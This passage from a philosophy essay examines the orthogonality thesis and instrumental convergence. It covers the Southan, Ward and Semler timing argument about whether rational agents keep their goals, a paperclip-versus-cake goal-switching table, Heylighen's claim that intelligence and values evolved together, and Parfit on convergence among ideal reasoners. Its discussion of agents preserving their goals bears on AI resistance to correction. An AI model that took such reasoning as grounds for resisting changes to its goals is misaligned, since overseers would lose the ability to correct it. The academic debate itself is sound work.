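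Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. On the weak version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *some* environment; on the strong version, this is true in *every* environment. Their examples count only against the strong version. They also think many agents competing for scarce resources might end up with nearly the same goals, but these would be the goals that helped them survive, which need not be moral.

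Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she does not press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, but not on the second, when she no longer has it. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

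A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent who doesn't press the button is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she will get one only if she presses it. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that she has not failed to achieve her goal while she still has it. The critic objects that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, and that she can fail to take them before the goal goes unachieved.

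The critic seems right about Marian. On the wide reading of the instrumental principle, her attitudes clash if she intends to finish the wall, believes that this requires her to intend to press the button, and does not intend to press it. The principle forbids her to keep the goal while knowingly letting it lapse, but it allows her to give up the goal at once. So Southan, Ward and Semler are right that the principle alone does not require anyone to keep a goal.

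However, an agent that plans ahead may have no reason to drop its goal, depending on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow, or make 10 paperclips today, switch its goal overnight to making cakes, and make 50 cakes tomorrow. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> measure success by today's goal and *V*<sub>2</sub> by whichever goal it has tomorrow, and let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be what happens on each day.

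| How the agent scores the two days | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By today's goal: *V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| By the goal it has on each day: *V*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *V*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 50 = 60 |

An agent that uses the first method keeps its goal, while one that uses the second would switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy. The second is not really what we normally mean by wanting paperclips. An agent that considered only today would be indifferent between keeping its goal and switching.

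Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent to achieve it, and that agents may keep their goals even if rationality doesn't require them to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards keeping those desires. So it is still reasonable to predict that agents that judge the future by clear present goals will keep those goals.

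People seldom have such clear goals. Bostrom suggests that they may let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are. Someone who is unsure what she ultimately wants can change her mind after a moral argument without going against any settled goal. An artificial agent with similarly unsettled aims might also change its mind, for better or worse.

### Did intelligence and values evolve together?

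Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis is unrealistic because intelligence and values evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without having to swallow the berry to learn that it is deadly. Its sense of taste both evaluates the berry and predicts the effect of eating it. Heylighen thinks that perception and reasoning in general developed to pick out what mattered for survival, so no evolved creature first builds a neutral picture of the world and then adds its goals.

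He also thinks that intelligence would not work without many values to direct attention. Chess players have about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are around 30<sup>60</sup> (4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to evaluate every action by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish. Heylighen says humans avoid this problem because their many competing values rule out most options before they consider them.

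According to Heylighen, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid it in a similar way. They learn from human writing which words plausibly come next, and absorb human values along with knowledge. If asked for a better paperclip factory, such a model would not suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that plausible.

This is a reason to think that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more *likely* than others. An agent that learned nearly everything from people may well have similar values. But Heylighen also says that developers need to train these models to refuse requests to make bombs or break into computer systems. The models must therefore be able to help with such things, and their knowledge alone does not guarantee good conduct.

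His argument about the number of possibilities counts against intelligent agents with a single goal only if they examine every possibility. Bostrom's thesis does not require the agent to find the *best* means to its goal. Chess programs beat every human player by using shortcuts to find promising moves, all for the single goal of winning. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts do not carry over easily to open-ended problems. Even so, Häggström's example of a heroin addict who robs his mother suggests that a person can notice many kinds of relevant facts while devoting himself almost entirely to one end.

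Even if intelligence and values always developed together, the values need not be moral ones. In evolved creatures, they would be whatever values helped their ancestors leave descendants. Heylighen's account gives no reason to expect that lions would stop killing cubs if they became more intelligent.

### Would ideal reasoners agree?

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit suggests that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He hoped this was true and thought it mattered a great deal, because if people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to believe that they can recognise moral truths.

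Agreement among humans would be weak evidence for realism. People share an evolutionary history and face similar problems in living together, so they might agree after long reflection because they started with similar values. Street could explain this agreement without appealing to independent moral truths. Agreement between people and language models would add little evidence if the models had learned their values from human writing.

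Agreement among agents with unrelated origins would be much more impressive. Suppose that humans, intelligent bees and machines that had never encountered human opinions all concluded that everyone's suffering matters equally. Shared feelings could not easily explain their agreement. A realist could say that they had all discovered the same truth, just as they might all discover that there are infinitely many primes.

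The realist would still have to exclude other explanations of the agreement. Agents that have to deal with one another might converge on honesty because it benefits them, as in the examples of Miller and colleagues. Korsgaard could say that they had all recognised what agency commits them to. The realist's explanation would be more convincing if these agents also agreed about how to treat those too weak to reward or punish anyone.

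It also matters whether the agents agree in their beliefs or in their goals. The paperclip-maker might agree with everyone else about what is right and still keep making paperclips. This would count against strong internalism but not against realism. Conversely, agents could all pursue the same goal without any moral beliefs.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we could think of an agent's goals as following a path while it reflects, and ask where such paths end. If the orthogonality thesis extends to stable goals, there are very many possible endpoints. If all three of Häggström's assumptions are true, there may be only one. There might also be a few, in which case an agent's final goals would depend on its starting goals.

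The same could be true of moral beliefs. If lions and humans reasoned flawlessly for as long as they liked and still disagreed about killing cubs, realism could still be true, because its definition doesn't imply that every reasoner can find the moral truth. A realist could say that the lions started too far from the truth for reasoning to help them, but he would then have to explain why he thinks humans started any closer.
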